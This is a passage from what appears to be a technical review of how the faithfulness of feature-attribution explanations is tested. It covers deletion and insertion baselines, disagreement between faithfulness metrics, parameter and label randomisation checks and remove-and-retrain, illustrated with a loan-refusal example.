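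They also proved that this can happen with a very simple model, whose output is a weighted sum of the features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … If the tester sets feature i to zero, the output falls by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking sorts features by wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input, produces this ranking. If the tester adds random noise instead, the change depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, and the best ranking is that of the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity at the input itself. Each method does best under one baseline, but both describe the model correctly, because Integrated Gradients measures how much a feature contributes compared with zero and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that feature.

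Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, because the curve starts from an image with no original content. They think the score mostly favours attributions that quickly make the image resemble the training data. If so, the stability of the rankings is not evidence that they are accurate.

None of the standard baselines both removed the information and kept the images familiar. Networks even made confident predictions for images that consisted only of baseline values, so they may not treat an image as blank just because it looks blank to a person. Picard's group therefore computes a baseline image for each model that produces zero activity just before the final layer. This reduces the trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar but doesn't eliminate it, and the computation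 may not find the best image. Using a different baseline for each model also makes scores harder to compare across models.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text by measuring how much accuracy the model lost. It lost the least when words were hidden from its attention mechanism or replaced with a mask symbol. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask symbol.

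### Filling the gap realistically

The tester can also fill the gap with something plausible, using an image generator to paint over the removed patch or a language model to suggest another word. The input then looks normal, but it may still contain the information the tester meant to remove.

Alice, for example, has a poor credit score, and people with her income, education and age may usually have one too. A realistic replacement would then be close to her real score, and the risk would hardly change, even if the bank's model relied on credit score more than on any other feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this kind of replacement, which depends on the remaining features, from drawing a value without regard to them. The two methods are equivalent only when the features are independent of each other.

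Picard and colleagues give a similar example with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, but when the tester removes it, the generator fills the gap with more snow. If the tester removes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, adding to the evidence the classifier uses. The test therefore works only if the model ignores the background, but whether it does is something the tester was trying to find out.

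Generated content can also introduce new evidence. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that a generator may fill the gap with something that belongs to another class. Similarly, a language model might well replace "excellent" with "terrible" in a film review. This might explain why Hase's group found that averaging over words suggested by a language model regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method of removing words.

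### Designing the evaluation to limit the shift

Some researchers accept imperfect replacements and change the test. Nieradzik and colleagues don't black out patches. They make tiny changes across the whole image to make the classifier give a wrong answer, then undo the changes pixel by pixel, in order of attribution, and measure how quickly the right answer returns. They tested 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and their score was the only one to pass all of their sanity checks. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first. But the tiny changes also come from the network's gradient, so the test may favor gradient-based methods.

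Blücher and colleagues measure how disruptive each method of removing patches is. They remove patches at random and average the model's support for its original answer as the image disappears. This average is also the score of a random ranking. It depends on the model as well as the removal method. Of two networks with the same design, only one had learned during training to ignore blank patches.

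If a baseline is very disruptive, the deletion curve drops quickly whether the explanation is good or bad. Removing the least important patches first is then more informative, because a good explanation should keep the output high for longer. With a gentle baseline, removing the most important patches first is more informative. Blücher's group therefore subtracts the area under the most-important-first curve from the area under the least-important-first curve, and calls the difference symmetric relevance gain. For Alice it is 0.192, the same gap as before. With this score, 40 ways of removing patches gave consistent rankings of the attribution methods, though consistent rankings can all be wrong in the same way. Picard and colleagues tried more methods and a wider choice of baselines and found that some inconsistency remained.

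The difference between the two areas is still in use. *What Helps---and What Hurts* uses it to compare its method, BiCAM, with others on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. BiCAM scores 0.382, and the next best method scores 0.369.

Another option is to build images from removable parts. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds from which a tester can cleanly remove a single body part. This largely avoids strange inputs, but an explanation method that works on artificial birds may not work on photographs.

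Language models raise a further difficulty when the tester hides words in proportion to their attributions, because the amount of text hidden then differs between methods with generally high and generally low attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this makes the comparison unfair, and adjusts the scores for how much information each method is expected to remove. The adjustment makes the amounts comparable, but the altered texts may still be unfamiliar to the model.

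### Training the model on masked inputs

The most direct reply is to train the model on altered inputs too. During training, Hase and colleagues gave the model a second copy of every example, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words masked at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on masked text improved by up to 22.9 points, and the method used to remove words mattered much less.

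Many explanations then scored worse, and the comprehensiveness of the rationales found by random search fell by up to 24 points. Hase's group thinks the earlier scores were high partly because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. These drops are the strongest evidence in their paper that the out-of-distribution problem has a large effect on the scores.

Hase and colleagues can't guarantee that the remedy removes all influence of the random starting point. The remedy also requires control over training, and it changes the model. If Alice's bank trained a new model this way after refusing her, the test would apply to the new model, not the one that refused her. The remedy therefore suits models that haven't been trained yet. It differs from retraining a model after removing features, which tests the explanation through the new model's accuracy.

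### Explanations built to maximise the score

If a good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score, a method could search for the ranking with the best scores. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) proposed solving for the best ordering directly, and Hase's group searched for the best rationales. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) presented Ra-NEM, a fast method that learns to optimise the insertion and deletion curves.

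Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce attributions for a classifier without changing the classifier. The second network ranks the pixels of each training image. Ra-NEM then picks a random number k, keeps roughly the top k pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally chose. A little random noise in the ranking makes this adjustment mathematically possible. The insertion area is the average probability of the originally chosen class over all values of k, so training on random values of k raises the area as a whole.

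Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. RISE, which appears in the table, estimates importance by hiding many random parts of the image.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier method of the same type) |
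| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. It was also the fastest method, averaging about 0.004 seconds, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE.

Ra-NEM trained with the same black and blurred replacements that the score uses, which may have raised its score. A version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, almost the same as the full version, so Ra-NEM has not just learned the quirks of one baseline. But the noise-only version still learned to keep the classifier's output high on damaged images, so this result can't show that the classifier uses the same pixels, in the same way, on the intact image.

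*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that an explanation can score well on the insertion test without reflecting how the classifier processed the original image. Zhang and McMillan optimised the insertion curve for each image separately. On ResNet50, this gave an insertion score of 0.849, far above the best existing method's 0.566, but the worst deletion score in the comparison. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the classifier's original prediction and repeated the insertion test. The optimised explanations kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods. With the optimised pixels, the classifier was mostly reaching the right answer through parts of the network that had mattered little for the original image.

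In another check, they started from an all-black image. The same optimisation made all six networks they tested predict a requested class at least 93% of the time. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimisation had created the patterns that the networks responded to.

Ra-NEM may be less prone to this, because one network has to rank the pixels of every image and can't tailor a pattern to each. Møller's group suggests that this restriction explains why Ra-NEM sometimes performs worse than other methods. Their paper reports neither of Zhang and McMillan's checks, though, so it's unclear whether Ra-NEM is in fact less prone to the problem.

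If faithfulness is defined as a good pair of curves, the method that best optimises the curves is the best explanation method, as Møller's title half-jokingly suggests. But if the curves are only evidence of faithfulness, a high score from a method optimised for them is weaker evidence than the same score from a method that wasn't, because some of the gain may come from flaws in the test. An evaluator who compares Ra-NEM with RISE on these curves is partly comparing a method trained for the test with one that wasn't.

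Hase and colleagues accept optimising sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but only for models trained on masked inputs. Zhang and McMillan prefer to constrain the optimisation so that the network's internal activity stays close to its activity on the original image. With their strictest constraint, the insertion score on ResNet50 fell from 0.849 to 0.590, still above every existing method they tested, and the black-image trick almost never worked. They recommend reporting an insertion score with a second check of this kind. But their channel test has no fixed pass threshold, and a version of it for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, did not distinguish the unconstrained method from two ordinary ones.

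## Why faithfulness tests disagree

Two faithfulness tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test may be measuring poorly, or the two may be measuring different properties that are both called faithfulness. More careful work can fix a poor measurement but can't determine which property the tester should measure.

### Three tests with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each put a different explanation first. The model takes four features, and each is either 1 (its real value) or 0 (its baseline value). The input to explain is 1111, for which the model's score is 20. The tests also need eight other scores:

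| One feature replaced | Score | Two features replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0111 | 8 | 0011 | 6 |
| 1011 | 17 | 1001 | 5 |
| 1101 | 18 | 0110 | 7 |
| 1110 | 19 | 1100 | 1 |

Restoring a feature never lowers the score, so the example doesn't depend on unusual model behavior. Dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

The candidates are three attributions, A, B and C. Infidelity uses all four numbers in an attribution, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only its two highest-ranked features, which form the rationale.

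| Explanation | Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For infidelity, replacing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A matches these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B is off by 10 for feature 1 and by 1 for features 2 and 3, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5. For sufficiency, keeping only B's features gives the input 0110, which scores 7, a drop of 13. For comprehensiveness, removing C's features gives 1100, which scores 1, a drop of 19.

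All of these results are correct. Feature 1 has the largest effect when the tester replaces it alone. Of the three rationales, B's preserves the most of the score by itself, and removing C's lowers the score the most. The answers differ largely because the features interact. Features 1 and 2 together are worth only 1, but adding features 3 and 4 brings the score to 20.

In a model that only added up a fixed contribution from each feature, sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not contradict each other, because a rationale that lowered the score more when removed would also preserve more of the score when kept alone. Infidelity could still disagree with both, since it depends on the size of the attributions.

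### The choices inside a test

Shanklin's group trace such reversals to three choices the tester makes: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The group rewrote eight published tests in terms of these choices and showed that each rewritten test ranks every pair of explanations as the original does.

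Some tests differ in only one choice. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, both reward a drop in output and differ only in which sets of features the tester removes. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds noise to the top-ranked features and rewards any change in the output, up or down. Replacing Alice's age raises her predicted risk, so a rationale containing age does worse on a test that rewards drops and better on one that rewards any change.

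In making these choices, testers decide what the explanation means. "Credit score and income" could mean that the refusal depended on those two features, or that those two were enough to produce it. An attribution could be a claim about order or size, as Alice's was, or only about which features are the top few. The explanation itself doesn't specify which meaning is intended. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified because it requires an accurate claim about the model but doesn't specify which claim. On their account, testers who disagree should ask which claim suits the explanation's use.

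### Other diagnoses

Faithfulness could instead be a contested concept, like fairness or privacy, where people disagree about what it means. One person might call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation, while another might require only that removing the features it names lowers the model's output. Shanklin's group replies that all eight tests use the same standard of accuracy, which is the model's scores on the inputs the tester compares.

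That agreement is partly a product of how they chose the tests. Their scheme admits only tests that use the model's scores on chosen inputs, which excludes retraining the model and looking inside it, and the paper limits its conclusion to these tests. Someone who cares about internal computation would call Zhang and McMillan's optimised explanations unfaithful, because the explanations worked largely through different parts of the network, but someone who cares only about outputs might not. So some of the disagreement across the whole field is probably about what faithfulness means.

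The remaining explanation is measurement error, meaning that the tests all measure the same quantity but some measure it inaccurately. The paper argues instead that its exact rewritings show that the tests define different quantities. This argument isn't decisive, because different formulas might still be imperfect measures of a single underlying faithfulness. Mercury and electrical thermometers, for example, both measure temperature, though one responds to the length of a column and the other to resistance.

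The four-feature example is a better argument. It involves no sampling or noise, and the tester already knows every score that matters. No further measurement would show whether A, B or C is the most faithful, because that depends only on what the tester wants the explanation to claim.

Shanklin and colleagues concede that the choice of baseline value can either introduce measurement error or change the question being asked. Suppose a bank has already decided to compare Alice with applicants who only just qualified. A poor estimate of their typical income is then a measurement error. But if the bank is still choosing between those applicants and its best customers, its choice changes the question.

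### Choosing a test for a refused loan

If faithfulness is incomplete, the purpose of the explanation can help complete it. Shanklin's group apply this idea to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. Legislators wanted these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or find errors in their records. The group examine the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Baseline Shapley shares.

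The setting is a fairly good guide to the choice of baseline. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with an approved applicant. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also learns more from a comparison with someone who barely qualified than with an outstanding customer. One method in the official interpretation of the rule compares the applicant with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. The rule doesn't require this baseline, because another example method in the official interpretation uses the average of all applicants.

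Knowing an explanation's purpose helps less when features interact. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley assigns the 4 to whichever of the two interacting factors it switches second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 2 on average.

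| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Drop if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would therefore name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the history or the utilisation alone would help more than correcting either named factor. If the high utilisation were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

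Other tests would lead to different notices. A lender that ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would name history and utilisation, although correcting both lowers the log-odds by 4, the same as correcting either one. A lender that used comprehensiveness would name missed payments and one of the interacting pair, because correcting those two lowers the log-odds by 7. A lender that used sufficiency would name missed payments and inquiries, as Baseline Shapley does, because those two alone preserve 5.5 of the total 9.5. The first of these notices best serves an applicant who can correct only one factor, and the second best serves an applicant who can correct two.

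The lender also can't simply switch to ranking factors by single corrections. Shanklin and colleagues point to a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any credit. Baseline Shapley handles that case sensibly and avoids counting a joint effect twice. But a notice lists reasons without amounts, so it's not obvious why double counting should decide which reasons an applicant sees. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open and don't examine which responses should count or how to combine them.

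A lender can at least record its choice. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for researchers to state which property takes priority when tests conflict, and why.

### How steady a single test is

If faithfulness tests disagreed only because faithfulness is incompletely specified, tests of different claims would give different results, but each test would be consistent. A test with serious measurement error would give different results when nothing relevant had changed, or a wrong result where the correct answer is known.

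The clearest evidence of measurement error comes from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023). Its procedure, MetaQuantus, makes changes to an image or a network that are too small to alter the prediction, and checks that a test's scores and rankings stay stable. It also makes changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should change the scores. A perfect test would get an overall MetaQuantus score of 1. On 206 ImageNet photographs, pixel flipping got 0.698 and faithfulness correlation 0.480.

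The problem is clearer in the rankings, where faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank before and after the small changes only 33% to 34% of the time. Guessing would do as well with three methods to rank. For pixel flipping, the figure was 71% to 72%. The claim under test stayed the same, so incomplete specification can't explain the changes in rank. The random choice of pixels and replacement values may be partly responsible, and near-ties between the methods would make rank changes more likely. Poor settings are a less likely cause, since Hedström's group tried twelve combinations of replacement value and set size and found little difference in the overall score.

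A test can give steady scores without measuring faithfulness. To check their procedure, Hedström and colleagues invented a dummy test that returned the same scores whatever the explanation. It passed every check involving small changes but failed every check involving large ones.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used measures from psychological testing to check whether a faithfulness test ranks saliency methods similarly from image to image. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for the AOPC test, and it fell to 0.37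 without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on AOPC.

Even a perfectly accurate test would give a low alpha if one method really were better on frogs and another on trucks, so a low alpha doesn't prove the unreliability that Tomsett's group inferred from it. Their stronger evidence is that the highest alpha fell from 0.48 to 0.22 when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, probably because the random colours added noise.

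### How far different tests agree

The same study's comparisons between tests support incomplete specification, because agreement depended more on what the tests measured than on how they replaced pixels. The correlation across images between two versions of AOPC with different replacement colours was 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the saliency method. The correlation between AOPC and a single-pixel deletion test was only 0.00 to 0.34.

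Tomsett and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods reversed between two versions of AOPC. SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient method came last. Some disagreement is expected because the two orders test different claims, roughly dependence and sufficiency. But the edge detector's success also suggests a flaw in the test, because the detector doesn't use the network. It rates large areas of flat colour as unimportant, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information that the network could use.

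Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, report little consensus among three tests on five tabular datasets. The tests were PGI, ablation (which disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's accuracy) and bottleneck distance (which compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of others). The researchers applied them to three attribution methods combined with four kinds of baseline, and included random explanations as a control.

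In the results from Barr's group, PGI and ablation chose the same three best combinations, in the same order, on all five datasets, although they differed further down the rankings. The disagreement at the top came from bottleneck distance, which gives better scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates. As Barr's group acknowledge, it includes no definition of faithfulness, and it would probably select a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad. Its disagreement with PGI and ablation is weak evidence for either diagnosis, because bottleneck distance is a doubtful test of faithfulness.

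Pooling results can also make tests seem to disagree more than they do. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores an explanation method by how well a predictor built from its attributions reproduces the model. This score's rank correlation with infidelity was 0.120 when all datasets and models were pooled, but 0.433 within a single dataset, model and data split, which is where someone would choose between methods. Its rank correlation with faithfulness correlation instead fell, from 0.628 when pooled to 0.452 within a single dataset, model and split.

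Faithfulness tests also disagree in recent work on other kinds of model. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness test and several others. Infidelity did not correlate with any of them, but it also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably, so noise is a likely cause. For written explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail faithfulness tests on a set of common-sense questions. The tests disagreed in 48% of cases on average (36% to 54% depending on the language model), close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

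### Tests with a known answer

Known true attributions should make it easier to tell the diagnoses apart, provided they describe the same property the test measures. Barr and colleagues used a logistic regression, whose true attributions they could calculate, and replaced the explanations for a growing share of rows with those of other rows. A good test should give a worse score at each step. Ablation did, but bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half the rows, and PGI scores did not follow the order of the steps.

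PGI's failure to detect the shuffling is better explained by what it measures than by measurement error. The true attributions multiplied each feature's weight by its value. PGI adds a little noise to the features, and how much the output changes with noise in a feature depends only on that feature's weight, as in the weighted sum that Picard and colleagues analysed. An explanation borrowed from another row would point to heavily weighted features about as well as the right one, so PGI could hardly detect the swap.

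On a set of spam emails, PGI's rankings also depended on how many features the tester disturbed. One baseline for Integrated Gradients did best with up to 11 features, another with 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. A claim about the top 11 features differs from a claim about the top 41, so incomplete specification could explain this disagreement too. But with one type of noise, PGI ranked random explanations above those made with the third baseline. With another type of noise, it ordered the baselines differently, which makes the result hard to trust.

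Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, reached the harshest verdict, that existing tests are not reliable enough for real use. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and one with textured ones. A decision tree reaches each output through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about single pixels, so they treated the pixels in that series as the true explanation. They expected this explanation to score 1 on three of the tests and 0 on infidelity.

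| Test | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate (single-pixel deletion) | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (a form of AOPC) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Much of the shortfall comes from the expected values. The maximum AOPC depends on the model, and even the best ordering of Alice's features scores only 0.208. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted them by impurity, which reflects how mixed the training examples were at each question and doesn't predict how far the output will move. The tree's outputs all lie between −1 and 1, so an infidelity of 86 million can only come from the scale of the attributions and pixel changes.

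The comparison between backgrounds is better evidence of measurement error. Blacking out pixels often changes nothing on a black background but creates an unfamiliar image on a textured one. Faithfulness correlation fell from 0.787 to 0.298, although the researchers derived the explanations the same way both times. But they had to train a separate tree for each set, so the background may not be the only cause.

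A less demanding check is whether a test can tell good explanations from bad ones. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines diagnosticity as the probability that a test favours the more faithful of two explanations. In practice, the study compared real explanations with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. This check can expose a test that is mostly noise, but it can't show whether to trust sufficiency or comprehensiveness when they rank two reasonable explanations in opposite orders.

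## Testing by changing the model or planting a known answer

The bank could alter its model instead of Alice's application, or build a model whose correct explanation it already knows. The VXAI review places these tests at its two highest levels of intervention.

### Scrambling the parameters

Adebayo and colleagues introduced parameter randomisation in 2018 as a check on saliency methods. For a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights, so a gradient explanation has to change when the tester randomises them.

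The tester replaces the weights in a deep network's output layer with random numbers and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. A method does better when the new maps resemble the original less. Adebayo's group measured resemblance in several ways, including rank correlation between the maps and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

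Gradient maps changed as the network was randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which calculates importance from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, gave much the same map however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM, also failed the test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM most resembled the output of an edge detector.

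For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on how the researchers treated negative attributions. When they removed the signs, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this multiplication makes the input's pattern appear in the map regardless of the model's parameters. They also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

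### Shuffling the labels

In label randomisation, the tester shuffles the labels of the training data, trains a new network on the shuffled data and compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. The new network can only memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo's group trained its networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right, but on new images they did no better than guessing. The group gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same after the shuffle, it could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

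Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and Adebayo's group thought an analyst could mistake them for maps from a properly trained network.

Dembinsky and colleagues note that some researchers shuffle only part of the labels. They found reports of the test only for feature attributions, though it would suit any form of explanation for which the tester can measure similarity. Deciding how much similarity is too much is harder, because a network that memorises images still has to respond to something in them. If the image is a digit on a black background, the network probably responds to the digit.

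### What a pass or a failure means

Sarpong and Commey call both randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. If a method passes them, a version that reverses the sign of every number in its attributions passes too. Alice's credit score then gets −0.20 and her age +0.03, so the ranking is backwards, but the rank correlation between two reversed attributions is the same as between the two originals.

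Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noise can also pass the randomization test, because unrelated random maps get close to the best possible SSIM score. Gradients in deep networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, so a gradient method may do well partly because it is noisy.

A failed test can also be misleading. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network and a trained one may both respond to it, so two similar maps could both be right. They designed tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. Guided backpropagation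 marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. It also passed on similar tasks with digits and shapes. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the model.

Binder's group adds that scrambling often leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers, not yet scrambled, don't respond to a patch of lake, then no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy information past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed a little would have been more faithful than one that changed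 completely.

This may explain why two tests gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on parameter randomisation, but clearly better on a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred ones. Binder's group accept that deletion tests have faults too. They recommend using parameter randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether the model affects the explanation at all, not for ranking methods that pass. That seems right, though even a "no" counts against a method only if the scrambled model responds to different things than the original did.

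### Revised randomisation tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts to repair the test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. It also scrambles the network from the input end, so that no learned features remain in the lower layers. Averaging made gradient-based methods score worse, as expected if noise had been improving their scores. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the differences remained.

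The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more disordered:

score = [ξ(scrambled) − ξ(original)] / ξ(original)

To compute ξ, the tester sorts the attribution values into bins, finds the share p of values in each bin and takes the entropy, −Σ p log p. A faithful method should get a positive score, because a random network has nothing orderly to explain. Pure noise scores about zero because it is equally disordered before and after the network is randomized, which removes the main flaw of the original test. But the new score ignores where the values are, so a map that moved the same values to entirely different pixels would also score zero.

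Researchers still use parameter randomisation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network's predictions for Hurricane Laura, uses it alongside deletion tests. The study calls what randomisation tests "sensitivity", a narrower name that suits what the test can establish, and reserves "faithfulness" for deletion. The researchers had to adapt both tests, partly because their network passes some of its input straight to the output.

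### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid the out-of-distribution inputs that deletion tests produce. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The new network has learned that the replaced pixels carry no information. A sharp fall in its accuracy on the altered test images counts in favour of the attributions.

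A control with randomly chosen pixels showed why retraining was needed. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. After the researchers replaced 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, rather than because they had lost information.

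Hooker's group also built a small dataset with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until all twelve uninformative features were gone.

The main experiment covered 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, and the researchers trained each network five times. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients over noisy copies of the image, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Squaring alone lifted the three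 basic methods slightly above random. Squaring moves strongly negative pixels from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so some of the poor results may reflect how the researchers turned attributions into rankings.

### Why retraining tests the data

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attributions describe. They argue that if its accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information. To detect such redundancy, they remove pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

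Removing features in stages doesn't solve the problem when we compare two explanations. Suppose income and credit score carry nearly the same information about default, but the bank's model relies heavily on credit score, slightly on education and not at all on income. A faithful attribution ranks credit score and education at the top. When the bank deletes those two from its records and retrains, the new model can use income instead and loses little accuracy. If the bank instead deletes the top two features of an unfaithful attribution, credit score and income, the new model has only education and age, and its accuracy falls. ROAR therefore scores the unfaithful attribution higher, because the score depends on the information in the bank's records, and the model that refused Alice is used only to produce the attributions.

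*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves a stronger point, that the ROAR score can improve while an attribution loses all its information about the model. In its example, two features are each decided by a coin flip, and the label always equals the first. The model's attributions are (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on which feature is more important to the model. Deleting the top-ranked feature removes the one that determines the label in the first case but not in the second. If both attributions are replaced with (3, 2.9), the test always deletes the first feature, so the retrained model can only guess. The ROAR score is then as good as it can be, even though the attribution no longer depends on the model.

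Song's group then looked for the same effect in photographs. They blurred existing saliency maps, which can't add information about the network, and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently.

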